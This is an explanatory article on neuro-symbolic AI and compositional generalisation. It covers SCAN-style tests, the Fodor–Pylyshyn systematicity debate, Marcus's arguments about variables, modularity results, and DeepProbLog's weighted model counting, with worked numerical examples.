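# Neuro-symbolic AI and compositional generalisation

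## What compositional generalisation and neuro-symbolic systems are

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols, rules or programs, which a computer manipulates by fixed procedures. Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts, each of which appeared in training. Advocates of neuro-symbolic systems argue that explicit structure provides this ability, and that a single network learning everything from data acquires it poorly or very inefficiently. They also argue that this structure makes a system more reliable and easier to interpret. Sceptics reply that a large network can learn the ability from varied enough data, without built-in symbols.

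### The "jump twice" test

Suppose a learner has to turn short English commands into actions. In training it sees "walk", with the answer WALK, and "walk twice", with the answer WALK WALK. It also sees "jump", with the answer JUMP, but only on its own. It is then tested on "jump twice", which a person would easily answer with JUMP JUMP. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a test of this kind from SCAN, their set of about 21,000 commands. They motivated it with the example of an invented verb, "to dax". Anyone who learns what it means immediately understands "dax twice".

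The rule that gives the right answer contains a variable. If act(x) is the action that x names, then act(x twice) = act(x) act(x) for any x. A learner that has stored "walk twice" as a unit can't use it to work out "jump twice", but one that has this rule needs no further evidence.

Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, concedes that a learner that only sees "jump" alone could reasonably conclude that it is a different sort of word from "walk" and not combine it with other words. English has such words ("thanks", for example, does not go with "twice"). A later version of the test avoids this problem by holding out a pair of modifiers. The learner sees "around" and "right" each with many partners, but never sees "around right". Failure on the simple "jump" test may therefore reflect a defensible reading of thin evidence, and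 the design of the training set matters as much as the test question.

### Shared parts, new compounds

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the general condition in set notation. Let P be the set of parts, R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of compounds, each compound being a choice of parts together with a rule. A test of compositional generalisation then requires

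- P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train, so that every part and every rule in the test also occurs in training;
- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, so that no compound occurs in both.

In the example, "walk" and "jump" are parts and "twice" is a rule. The training set contains the compound (walk, twice), and the test set contains (jump, twice).

Some researchers also require the parts to be equally frequent in training and test, not just present in both. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) applies this stricter standard to logic puzzles. By that standard, the "jump" test is slightly unfair, since "jump" appears in every test command but only a small share of the training commands.

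Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned the condition into a matter of degree. Their illustration uses questions about films. A learner trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test asks "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The parts, which they call atoms, are the same on both sides. To measure how far two collections differ, they compute

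D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

where p is an item's share of the training data, q is its share of the test data, and the sum runs over all items. For atoms they set α to 0.5, and for compounds to 0.1. The low value makes mere presence in training count for a lot. Take a compound that makes up 10 per cent of the test data and 1 per cent of the training data. With α at 0.5 it adds about 0.03 to the sum; with α at 0.1 it adds about 0.08, close to the 0.10 it would add if it were equally common in both. A good test, on this account, has the highest compound divergence available while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. The hardest splits that Keysers and colleagues built from their own data reach a compound divergence of about 0.7 out of 1, so complete separation is an ideal more than a description of what benchmarks do.

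All of this depends on what counts as a part, and researchers disagree about that. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, distinguish two cases. In lexical generalisation, a familiar word appears in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject of the sentence in training and becomes the object in the test. In structural generalisation, a whole type of phrase appears in a new position. Training contains phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test has "The pizza in the oven burned". If a noun with a prepositional phrase attached is just another noun phrase, this test also puts a familiar part in a new place. Some researchers instead call the test unfair because the learner has never had evidence that a phrase of this shape can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues think that this standard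 of fairness is too strict. The dispute has no purely formal answer, because the classical principle of compositionality (the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine) does not specify what the parts are. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, point out that treating every expression as a single part with its own meaning satisfies the principle trivially.

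### Systematicity, productivity and ordinary generalisation

Ordinary generalisation, systematicity and productivity are easily confused. Ordinary generalisation is success on new examples from the same source as the training data. Systematicity means that a learner that can handle one combination can also handle structurally related ones. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The term comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who made it central to an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Productivity is the ability to handle expressions larger than those already seen. A productive learner that has seen "A and B" can handle "A and B and C", and in principle expressions of any length or depth.

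Lake and Baroni's commands show the difference, because the same collection can be split into training and test sets in several ways. A random split tests ordinary generalisation. The command "look around left twice and jump right twice" may be new as a whole, but training will have included both halves. Keeping every compound command with "jump" out of training tests systematicity. A split by length tests productivity, with training on commands that need at most 22 actions and testing on commands that need 24 to 48.

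None of these abilities guarantees the others. Baroni notes that a language could be productive without being systematic, if its speakers formed new expressions by blending old ones in inconsistent ways. The reverse also happens, since people know how "and" works but still lose track of a sentence with forty conjuncts. Good results on a random division of the data are weak evidence of systematicity, because a learner can get them by matching each new example to similar training examples.

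Hupkes and colleagues argue that any learner that succeeds on unseen sequences must be recombining pieces of some kind. They therefore prefer to ask whether the learner's pieces and rules are the ones people think underlie the data.

### What an end-to-end network is

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a threshold or some other non-linear function, and passes the outcome on. The weights are learned through training rather than set by hand. For each training example, the loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

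A network with a single weight can illustrate the step. The network multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 0.5, so an input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a larger weight would reduce the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from the weight raises it to 0.9, which brings the output to 1.8 and the error down to 1.44. Large networks repeat this kind of adjustment across billions of weights.

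In an end-to-end (or monolithic) network, this single procedure shapes everything between the raw input and the final answer. Older systems often relied on features that engineers had designed. In end-to-end learning, as *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the early layers learn whatever features help the later ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, works this way. Its designers provide a mechanism that lets each position in a text draw information from the others, and training determines what information flows.

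The loss function has no term for slots or rules. A network may learn to treat "twice" as an operation on any verb, because doing so lowers the error on the training commands. But learning "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice" as three separate facts lowers that error just as well. The empirical dispute is mainly about which of these solutions gradient descent finds, and under what conditions.

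### Symbols, rules, modules and engines

On the symbolic side the designers write the structure down. A symbol is a discrete token with a defined set of possible values, and a rule states how symbols constrain or produce one another. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, use a small example from academic life:

happy ⇒ (coffee ∨ publication)

In words, the rule is that someone is happy only if there is coffee or a publication. Each of the three symbols is true or false, and the rule excludes only one of the eight possible assignments, the one with happiness but neither coffee nor a publication. A symbolic engine is a program that manipulates such symbols by fixed rules. Logic solvers, planners, programming-language interpreters and proof checkers are all symbolic engines. Given that someone is happy and there is no coffee, a logic solver derives that there is a publication,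 and it would apply the same steps to any other three symbols in the same pattern.

A module is a component that has its own function and a defined interface and can be reused in different arrangements. It may be ordinary code or a small neural network. If "twice" is a module that accepts any sequence of actions and returns it doubled, then it will return the right result for twice(jump) the first time it is given "jump". This requires that someone supply the module or some procedure learn it, and that the input be in a form the module accepts. A photograph of a person jumping, for example, must first be converted into the symbol "jump". Linking a symbol to the things in the input that it should stand for is called symbol grounding, and in most neuro-symbolic systems a neural network has to do it.

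### How much the label covers

A neuro-symbolic system uses both neural networks and a symbolic engine or explicit rules for learning or inference. Many people use the term more loosely.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a much-cited list of six types of neuro-symbolic system. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, note that the first type corresponds to conventional neural networks. It takes words as input and produces words as output, with only neural processing in between. Kautz called this the "standard operating procedure", according to *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The last type is a fully integrated system, and Scaraggi and colleagues report that Kautz thought no example of it existed. However, Mättas, Järv and Tammet give examples in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*.

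Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, accept the breadth of neuro-symbolic AI, describing it as a "broad church" of frameworks with no single method in common. They even consider AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, to be in the spirit of the approach, because its designers built geometric constraints into it.

Mättas and colleagues draw the line more tightly. They ask for an explicit symbolic representation whose operations have a defined meaning, and they require those operations to constrain, check or otherwise enter into training or inference. A language model that looks up documents before it answers does not qualify. One that writes a database query, which a query engine then executes, does. Nor does a model's written-out reasoning count as symbolic by default; it needs a structure that some program can check or run. (Whether a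 general-purpose code interpreter is enough remains contested.)

De Smet and De Raedt are narrower still, and offer a formula. Imagine a network that looks at a camera image from a mathematics department and estimates the probability of each symbol in their rule: say 0.9 for "happy", 0.5 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "publication". If the three are independent, the one forbidden assignment has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the rule holds with probability 0.64. Adding up the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting. De Smet and De Raedt define neuro-symbolic inference as a generalisation of it,

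F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω),

in which ω ranges over assignments, l picks out those that the formula φ allows, b is the weight that the neural part gives to each, and m says how to measure the space of assignments. They fit 26 existing systems into this mould. It suits logic with learned weights very well, and has less to say about a language model that hands a problem to a planner and reads back the result.

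The claim that neuro-symbolic systems generalise better than conventional networks has no clear meaning if conventional networks also count as neuro-symbolic. Under the strict definition, which requires a symbolic part that performs some of the computation, researchers can test the claim by comparing systems with and without that part on the same task.

Systems that meet the strict reading join their two halves in three main ways:

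- Rules attached to a network: designers write logical rules that shape the network's training or constrain its outputs, as in DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.
- Modules or programs assembled for each problem: the system chooses and arranges reusable components to suit the question in hand, then runs the result.
- Language models that call symbolic engines: the model translates a problem into a formal language and a solver or proof checker does the rest, as in Logic-LM, which turns ordinary English into logical formulas.

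### Where the sides part

Advocates and sceptics disagree on four questions. One is whether end-to-end networks still fail on new combinations. Small transformers have often failed on tests designed to check this, but the largest language models keep getting more capable, and Moisio and colleagues consider it an open question when transformers generalise compositionally.

Another question is where the gains of neuro-symbolic systems come from. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that explicit rules and reusable components help with unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. But a designer who supplies the right rules has also built in a good deal of information about the answer, so a fair comparison has to separate the benefit of modularity from the benefit of that information.

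The symbols a neuro-symbolic system learns may not match the concepts they are named after. For example, a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and every decision to stop will still be correct. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and symbols learned this way may fail when reused in other tasks.

The gains in reliability and interpretability both have limits. A symbolic part can guarantee that outputs satisfy a specification, the formal statement of what the system must do. Marra and colleagues stress that this guarantee helps the user only if the specification captures what the user wanted and the symbols have their intended meaning. Similarly, a trace of the symbolic steps shows how the conclusion followed from the symbols, but not how the network arrived at those symbols.

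## The argument that symbolic structure must be built in

The case for built-in symbols began as an argument about the human mind. By the late 1980s many psychologists had taken up connectionism, the view that networks of simple units are good models of thinking. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that such networks fail to explain some of the most basic facts about thought. Others have since added arguments about learning, data and logic. If they work, some of these arguments would show that end-to-end networks cannot generalise to new combinations at all, while others would show at most that networks do so unreliably or only with an enormous amount of data.

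### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The argument starts from three features of thought. Thought is productive, meaning that there is no fixed limit on what people can think. It is systematic, as the example of John and Mary showed. It is also inferentially coherent, meaning that anyone who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" can make the same kind of inference from any other pair of statements joined by "and".

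The argument rests mainly on systematicity, the observation that abilities come in related groups. This is much harder to deny than the claim that human competence is unlimited, which nobody lives long enough to demonstrate. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) regard systematicity as a stronger argument than productivity because it needs a weaker assumption.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then ask what kind of system would have these features. Their answer is what they call a Classical architecture, which has two properties:

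- Its representations have parts. The expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A", and its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement.
- Its operations respond to that structure. A single rule takes anything of the form P&Q and produces P, however complicated P and Q are.

They illustrate the contrast with two simple machines. The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. Both machines get from A&B to A. But the labels on the nodes are only notes for the human reader. The node for "A&B" has no part that means A, and the machine would run exactly the same if someone swapped the labels. To get from C&D to C, the connectionist machine needs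 another pair of nodes and another connection.

This leads to a dilemma for connectionists. If a network has no representations with parts, then understanding "John loves Mary" and understanding "Mary loves John" are separate abilities, and it is an accident if the network has both. If it does have such representations, and operations that respond to their structure, then it is a symbolic system running on a network, and connectionism has offered no rival theory of the mind. Russin and colleagues call this second charge the "mere implementation" objection.

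The objection concedes a good deal. Fodor and Pylyshyn say outright that a network "can perfectly well implement a Classical architecture", so they never claimed that networks are incapable of systematic behaviour. As Woydt and colleagues read them, one systematic network would not refute them, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. (Lake and Baroni claimed in 2023 to have found one, and Woydt and colleagues dispute it.)

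The objection that a network merely implements a symbolic system matters little to engineers. Someone who wants a dependable translation system won't mind if the network inside it turns out to implement symbols. The argument is still useful to engineers as a warning that nothing in an ordinary network guarantees systematicity, though it doesn't establish how often training produces it anyway.

### Structure spread across a network

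Some connectionists responded by dismissing the supposed regularities of thought as spurious, according to *Connectionism and the language of thought*. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a general method for putting such representations into networks.

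Smolensky's method represents each filler (such as John) and each role (such as the one who loves) as a list of numbers. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a grid, and adding the grids for all the filler-role pairs gives the whole structure. Say that John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), while the lover's role is (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved's is (−0.8, 0.6). Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes a grid with −1.8 and 2.6 in its top row and 0.4 and 2.2 in its bottom row. To recover the lover, multiply each row by the lover's role and add up:

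- −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1
- 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The same steps work for "Mary loves John" and for any other pair of fillers.

The numbers for John and Mary don't appear anywhere in Smolensky's grid, and Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made this the centre of their answer in 1990. When a Classical machine writes "A&B" it also writes "A", so the part is physically present and can affect what happens next. They argued that the parts in Smolensky's grid can't cause anything because they aren't physically there and can only be calculated. They added that an engineer could build a network that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" just as easily as one that represents both. In their view, systematicity has to follow from the architecture.

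Russin and colleagues report that Robert Hadley thought this demand too strong, because a programmer can make a Classical machine unsystematic too, for example by writing a rule that works for every name except "Mary". The philosopher David Chalmers raised a more damaging objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks rests on basic features that all networks share, and they give no reason to exempt networks that implement symbolic systems. If the argument worked, it would prove that a symbolic system running on a network also lacks systematicity, which nobody in the debate believes. Chalmers had also trained a network to turn compressed encodings of active sentences into encodings of passive ones without unpacking them first, so the structure hidden in those encodings evidently affected the network's output.

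The connectionists have the stronger argument about whether networks can represent symbolic structure, but their examples are weaker evidence that networks can learn it. Smolensky chose the roles by hand, and Chalmers's encoder received each sentence already divided into its parts. Both designers therefore supplied some of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked.

### Rules with variables

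*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) turned the dispute into one about learning. Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, argued that people can apply a rule to any item because the rule contains a variable. A computer's copy instruction similarly copies whatever is in a memory register, whether or not that pattern has been there before. Marcus cited an experiment by Tomasello and Olguin in which children under 23 months heard an invented noun only as the subject of a sentence and then used it as an object.

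Marcus used the identity function f(x) = x, the simplest rule with a variable, to show how networks generalise. The training set contains fifteen even numbers written as five binary digits, from 00010 to 11110, each paired with itself as the correct output. The test item is the odd number 11111. In Marcus's informal tests, adults consistently answered 11111. A standard network that has learned all fifteen training cases typically answers 11110.

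This happens because training changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the last input unit is never active and the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit is also 0 in every training case, so training pushes that unit's output towards 0. Separate weights handle each digit, so what the network learns about the other four digits doesn't carry over to the last one, and training on more even numbers would not help.

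The network could easily represent the identity function with five connections, each with a weight of 1 from an input digit to the matching output digit. Nothing in the training data steers gradient descent towards that solution rather than one that always turns off the last digit, since both fit the data perfectly.

Marcus generalises from this case by defining a training space. A test item lies inside the space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, and outside it otherwise. The kinds of network he examined may do well inside the space. After training on 100 of the 104 facts about two family trees, a network by Geoffrey Hinton got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. But each person had a separate input unit, so a new family member would have fallen outside the space.

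This is a real argument that the networks and encodings it covers cannot generalise as people do, but it covers less than it may seem to. Marcus stresses that the training space depends on how the designer encodes the input. If a single unit represented the size of the number, a network trained on 2, 4 and 6 could learn to multiply by 1 and would then give the right answer for 7. Marcus's proof covers feedforward networks and simple recurrent networks, the standard designs of the 1990s. Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying in one place can apply in another. Russin and colleagues describe parts of trained language models that search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieve what followed it. This is a simple operation over a variable, and the models learned it without anyone programming it in.

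The test is also harder than the usual test of compositional generalisation, in which every part occurs in training. The training data contained "1" many times but never in the last place, so the test meets that condition only if a part is a symbol regardless of its position. Marcus's argument is therefore strongest against designs that treat the same symbol in two places as two unrelated things.

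### Why memorising fails

Another argument needs only arithmetic. Suppose each problem consists of five different parts from a stock of 100, and their order doesn't matter. The number of possible problems is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.

A training set with a million different problems would cover about 1.3 per cent of the possible problems. A learner that stored each answer whole would have no basis for answering the other 98.7 per cent. If the million problems were a random sample, though, each part would occur in about 50,000 of them, and each pair of parts in about 2,000. That is plenty of evidence about the parts and how they affect one another in pairs, but a learner can use it only by carrying over what it learns from one combination to another.

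Russin and colleagues describe a smaller example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another knows the meaning of each sentence separately. The two behave identically until someone introduces a new name in a single sentence. Only the first speaker can then understand sentences that combine that name with the other nine predicates.

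The numbers imply that a successful learner must reuse parts, but not that anyone has to build the parts in, since a network might find them during training. An advocate who uses the numbers to argue against end-to-end networks must also claim that finding the parts would itself take a very large amount of data or computation.

### Modules that match the task

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, tried to work out how much a learner gains from having the right modules. They measure the gain in sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given level of error. The tasks they consider have the form

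y(x) = (1/√k) Σ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx).

The input x has m dimensions, which are numbers that can vary independently. Each of the k component functions yⱼ depends only on a small selection or mixture of those numbers, which Uⱼ picks out, and the answer is the scaled sum of the components. In the paper's model of learning, a monolithic network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with m. If a network has modules of the same form as the task, each module has only a small problem to learn, and the number of examples needed doesn't depend on m.

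Built-in structure can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that learning a curve with one input takes ten well-spaced examples. A learner with no built-in assumptions about how its inputs interact has to cover every combination of values, which takes 10,000 examples for four inputs and 100 million for eight. If each output depends on just one input, and this is built into the learner, ten examples could be enough for any number of inputs, because each example supplies a point on every curve.

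The mathematics rests on strong assumptions. Boopathy and colleagues treat a network as a linear function of its weights, which real networks are not, and assume that the modules' outputs add up. They therefore also ran experiments on two tasks: learning sums of sine waves, and labelling several small photographs joined into a single input. Their modular networks beat monolithic ones on both tasks and could classify combinations of photographs not seen together in training.

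Before ordinary training began, however, a special procedure searched for input directions for those networks along which small weights could fit the data, on the theory that the wrong directions would require large ones. Without this procedure, a modular network starting from random directions did worse than the monolithic network on the main sine-wave task. On a non-linear variant, plain modularity did help, reducing the test error from the monolithic network's 1.30 to 0.56, and the procedure reduced it further to 0.39. Even with the procedure, the number of examples needed rose with the number of dimensions, which Boopathy and colleagues put down to the difficulty of training modular networks.

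A mismatch between the built-in structure and the task can remove the advantage and even make the task impossible to learn. Suppose the right answer is the product of two inputs, each of which is 1 or −1, and the designer gives each input to a separate module and adds the results. The total should be 1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ, so the totals for the two equal cases should sum to 2 and those for the two unequal cases should sum to −2. But both sums contain the same four module outputs, so they have to be equal. No amount of training data can fix this, whereas a small monolithic network could learn the task from four examples.

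The case for building in modules depends partly on how hard they are to learn. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks on tasks in which each output depended on a single input. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed all the inputs and then cancelled out the irrelevant ones. When training included noise that grew with each unit's activity, or an equivalent penalty, the networks separated into modules, but the number of examples required rose exponentially with the number of inputs. Networks that were modular from the start learned faster and extrapolated well beyond their training data.

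This is probably the best quantitative evidence for advocates of built-in structure. It supports a conclusion about efficiency, that on a modular task, a learner that already has the right modules may need vastly fewer examples than one that has to find them. The need for an exponential number of examples applies to a learner that is open to any function, and no practical network is quite that unconstrained. A learner may also need to find the modules only once and can then reuse them on later tasks. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution did something like this for the brain, and pretraining on a huge body of text might do it for a language model.

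### The case in 2026

Belle and Marcus argue against relying on scale alone, listing six weaknesses of purely neural models. Two bear directly on compositional generalisation: the models struggle with reasoning that has several levels of structure, and they perform worse when conditions differ from those in training. The other four are that the models need a lot of data, don't easily take in expert knowledge, are hard to explain, and can produce outputs that break known constraints. Some of these are reasons to want symbols for purposes other than generalisation, since an end-to-end network could generalise perfectly and still be impossible to explain.

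Logical reasoning still works when one symbol replaces another, but Belle and Marcus think it plausible that language models do well on familiar problems and stumble on slight variations. Their main conclusion is that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". They cite studies of planning and puzzle-solving, including one by researchers at Apple, and count AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as a success for their approach. The studies tested models from 2025 and earlier, so they can't establish a permanent limit.

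Elsewhere Belle and Marcus more cautiously call neuro-symbolic AI "likely necessary" but not sufficient, because they think reliable answers about the world require a model of it. A sceptic can accept that and still ask why the model has to consist of explicit symbols. Belle and Marcus also regard adding an explicit program-like bias to a network as essentially a neuro-symbolic step, which means that many possible repairs to a neural network would count in their favour. Their evidence supports the claim that neural networks are unreliable.

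Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, put more emphasis on cost. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out rigorous abstractions. For other fields, they propose writing the abstractions down, for example as knowledge graphs (collections of facts linked by named relations), and training small specialist models on exercises generated from them. They accept that transformers can learn compositional structure, but say this depends heavily on the training set-up and on how well the data cover the possible combinations. Much of the symbolic processing in this proposal, such as generating the exercises, happens before training starts, and the model trained on the exercises could be an ordinary end-to-end network.

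Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) make a much stronger claim, which is also the title of their paper: *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. They study syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories, such as "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are Z". There are 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. By their definition, a system reasons at the symbolic level if it can identify any valid syllogism and construct a counterexample to any invalid one, even on inputs unlike its training data.

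Proponents of built-in symbolic structure give two main reasons why training on data can't replace it. The first is that a language model divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next words, so it can't give two different valid continuations a probability of 1 each. For example, "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply both that all A are C and (if there are any A) that some A are C. The second reason is that end-to-end training has conflicting goals. A network that is good at recognising objects fills in the missing parts of an image, but a deduction must not add anything to its premises.

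Dong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which judged all 256 forms correctly when the categories had long random names, but gave a wrong explanation in 25 of those cases. They also tested Euler Net, an image network that reads each premise as a picture of two circles. It had scored 99.8 per cent on its standard test, but scored 56 per cent on randomly generated circles. Repeated retraining on its own errors raised this to a peak of 97.8 per cent. When shown half-circles, it sometimes filled in the missing halves and drew a conclusion from the completed circles.

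These results don't justify the word "cannot". The point about probability applies to a model that must choose a single continuation, but a model can be asked about each conclusion separately and answer "yes" both times. GPT-5 got its perfect score by judging one argument at a time. Dong and colleagues say the faulty explanations will persist because training stops once accuracy reaches 100 per cent, but a developer could also score the explanations. The half-circles do pose a problem for any system that interprets images, including a neuro-symbolic system whose first stage is a neural network.

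Their preferred alternative, the sphere neural network, avoids that problem by starting from statements. It represents "all X are Y" as one sphere inside another, then tries to arrange the spheres so that all the statements hold. It needs no training data. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), the network correctly classifies all 24 valid and all 232 invalid forms of syllogism, taking about 64 seconds on average for a valid one. This shows that built-in structure can achieve complete accuracy on a small, closed problem whose rules the designer already knows. The experiments are also evidence that the trained networks are unreliable, since Euler Net failed on unfamiliar pictures and GPT-5 sometimes gave bad reasons for correct answers.

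## Attaching logical rules to a neural network

Unlike the sphere neural network, most neuro-symbolic systems have to extract their symbols from images, sound or text. Training a network to do this would be simple if someone labelled every symbol in every example, but this is expensive. Several kinds of neuro-symbolic system therefore learn from labels for the final answer alone, and use the rules to work out what the answer implies about the symbols.

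### Learning digits from their sums

The standard example comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*. They took pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each pair only with the sum of its digits. Their system, DeepProbLog, extends the logic programming language ProbLog. Its program for this task has one rule, which in words is:

Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit x, Y shows the digit y, and Z = x + y.

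A neural network supplies the "shows" part by outputting ten probabilities for each image, one per digit, which add up to 1. The designers write the addition rule, and training never changes it.

Suppose that the network gives image A a probability of 0.1 of being a 0, 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 2. It gives image B a probability of 0.3 of being a 1 and 0.7 of being a 2. The label for the pair is 3. Two readings of the images fit that label:

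- A is 1 and B is 2, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- A is 2 and B is 1, with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

The system multiplies the probabilities within each line because it treats the two images as independent, and adds the results because the two lines can't both be true. The probability that the sum is 3 is 0.59. The loss is −ln 0.59, or about 0.53, and would be 0 if the system assigned the right sum a probability of 1.

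The gradient of this loss shows how to change the network. A small increase in the probability that A is 1 raises the total by 0.7 times as much, since B is 2 with probability 0.7. The same increase for "A is 2" raises it by 0.3 times as much. Raising the probability that A is 0 has no effect, because B would then have to be 3, which has probability 0. Dividing these values by 0.59 and changing the sign gives the slopes of the loss, which are −1.19 for "A is 1", −0.51 for "A is 2" and 0 for "A is 0". For image B, the slopes are −1.36 for "B is 2" and −0.17 for "B is 1".

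Four of these slopes are negative, but the probabilities for one image have to add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Only the readings "A is 1" and "B is 2" gain, because their slopes are below −1. In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove more generally that the gradient is the same as if someone had labelled each image with its posterior, meaning the probability of each digit once the sum is known. Here the pair (1, 2) accounts for 0.56 / 0.59, or 95 per cent, of the probability that the sum is 3.

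| Reading | Network's probability | Posterior, given a sum of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A is 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A is 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B is 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B is 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each training step moves the network part of the way from the middle column to the right-hand one. At the start, when the network's outputs are close to random, the most informative pairs are those with a sum of 0 or 18, because only 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 produce them. Once the network recognises some digits, other sums become informative too. (Correct sums don't always mean correct symbols. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that a system might use the symbols meant for the left digit to record the right one.)

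Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a conventional image network that had to choose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned much faster and was more accurate in the end. A second conventional network, which applied the same weights to each image separately, did better than the first but worse than DeepProbLog. They then changed the program so that it could build numbers out of several digits, trained the system on single digits and tested it on three-digit numbers. It still worked, though accuracy fell somewhat because one misread digit makes the whole answer wrong. In another task, they gave the system a sorting program and left it to learn only when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 without error.

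These are real cases of generalisation to new and larger combinations. But the program fully specified how digits combine, so the network only had to learn what each digit looks like.

### From digits to any formula

To answer a query, ProbLog first collects every instance of a rule that could affect the answer. It rewrites these as a single formula made of true-or-false symbols, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit gives the weighted model count,

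WMC(φ; w) = Σ_{I ⊨ φ} Π_{l ∈ I} w(l).

This is the general form of the calculation in the coffee and publication example. Here φ is the formula, I is an assignment that satisfies it, and w(l) is the probability that one symbol has the value it takes in I. In the digit example φ is "the sum is 3", and the two assignments with non-zero weight contribute 0.56 and 0.03.

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, use the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c), where a, b and c have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Four of the eight assignments satisfy it, and their weights add up to 0.475. They also show that the slope for any symbol x is the difference between two smaller counts:

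∂WMC(φ) / ∂w(x) = WMC(φ | x) − WMC(φ | ¬x).

For example, if b is true, the formula holds only when c is true, which has a probability of 0.25. If b is false, it holds only when a is true, which has a probability of 0.5. The slope for b is the difference, 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so training to make the formula more likely will lower the probability of b. Anyone who can compute the slopes can also use this identity to find the count, so computing exact gradients is as hard as exact counting.

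### Rules as a training penalty

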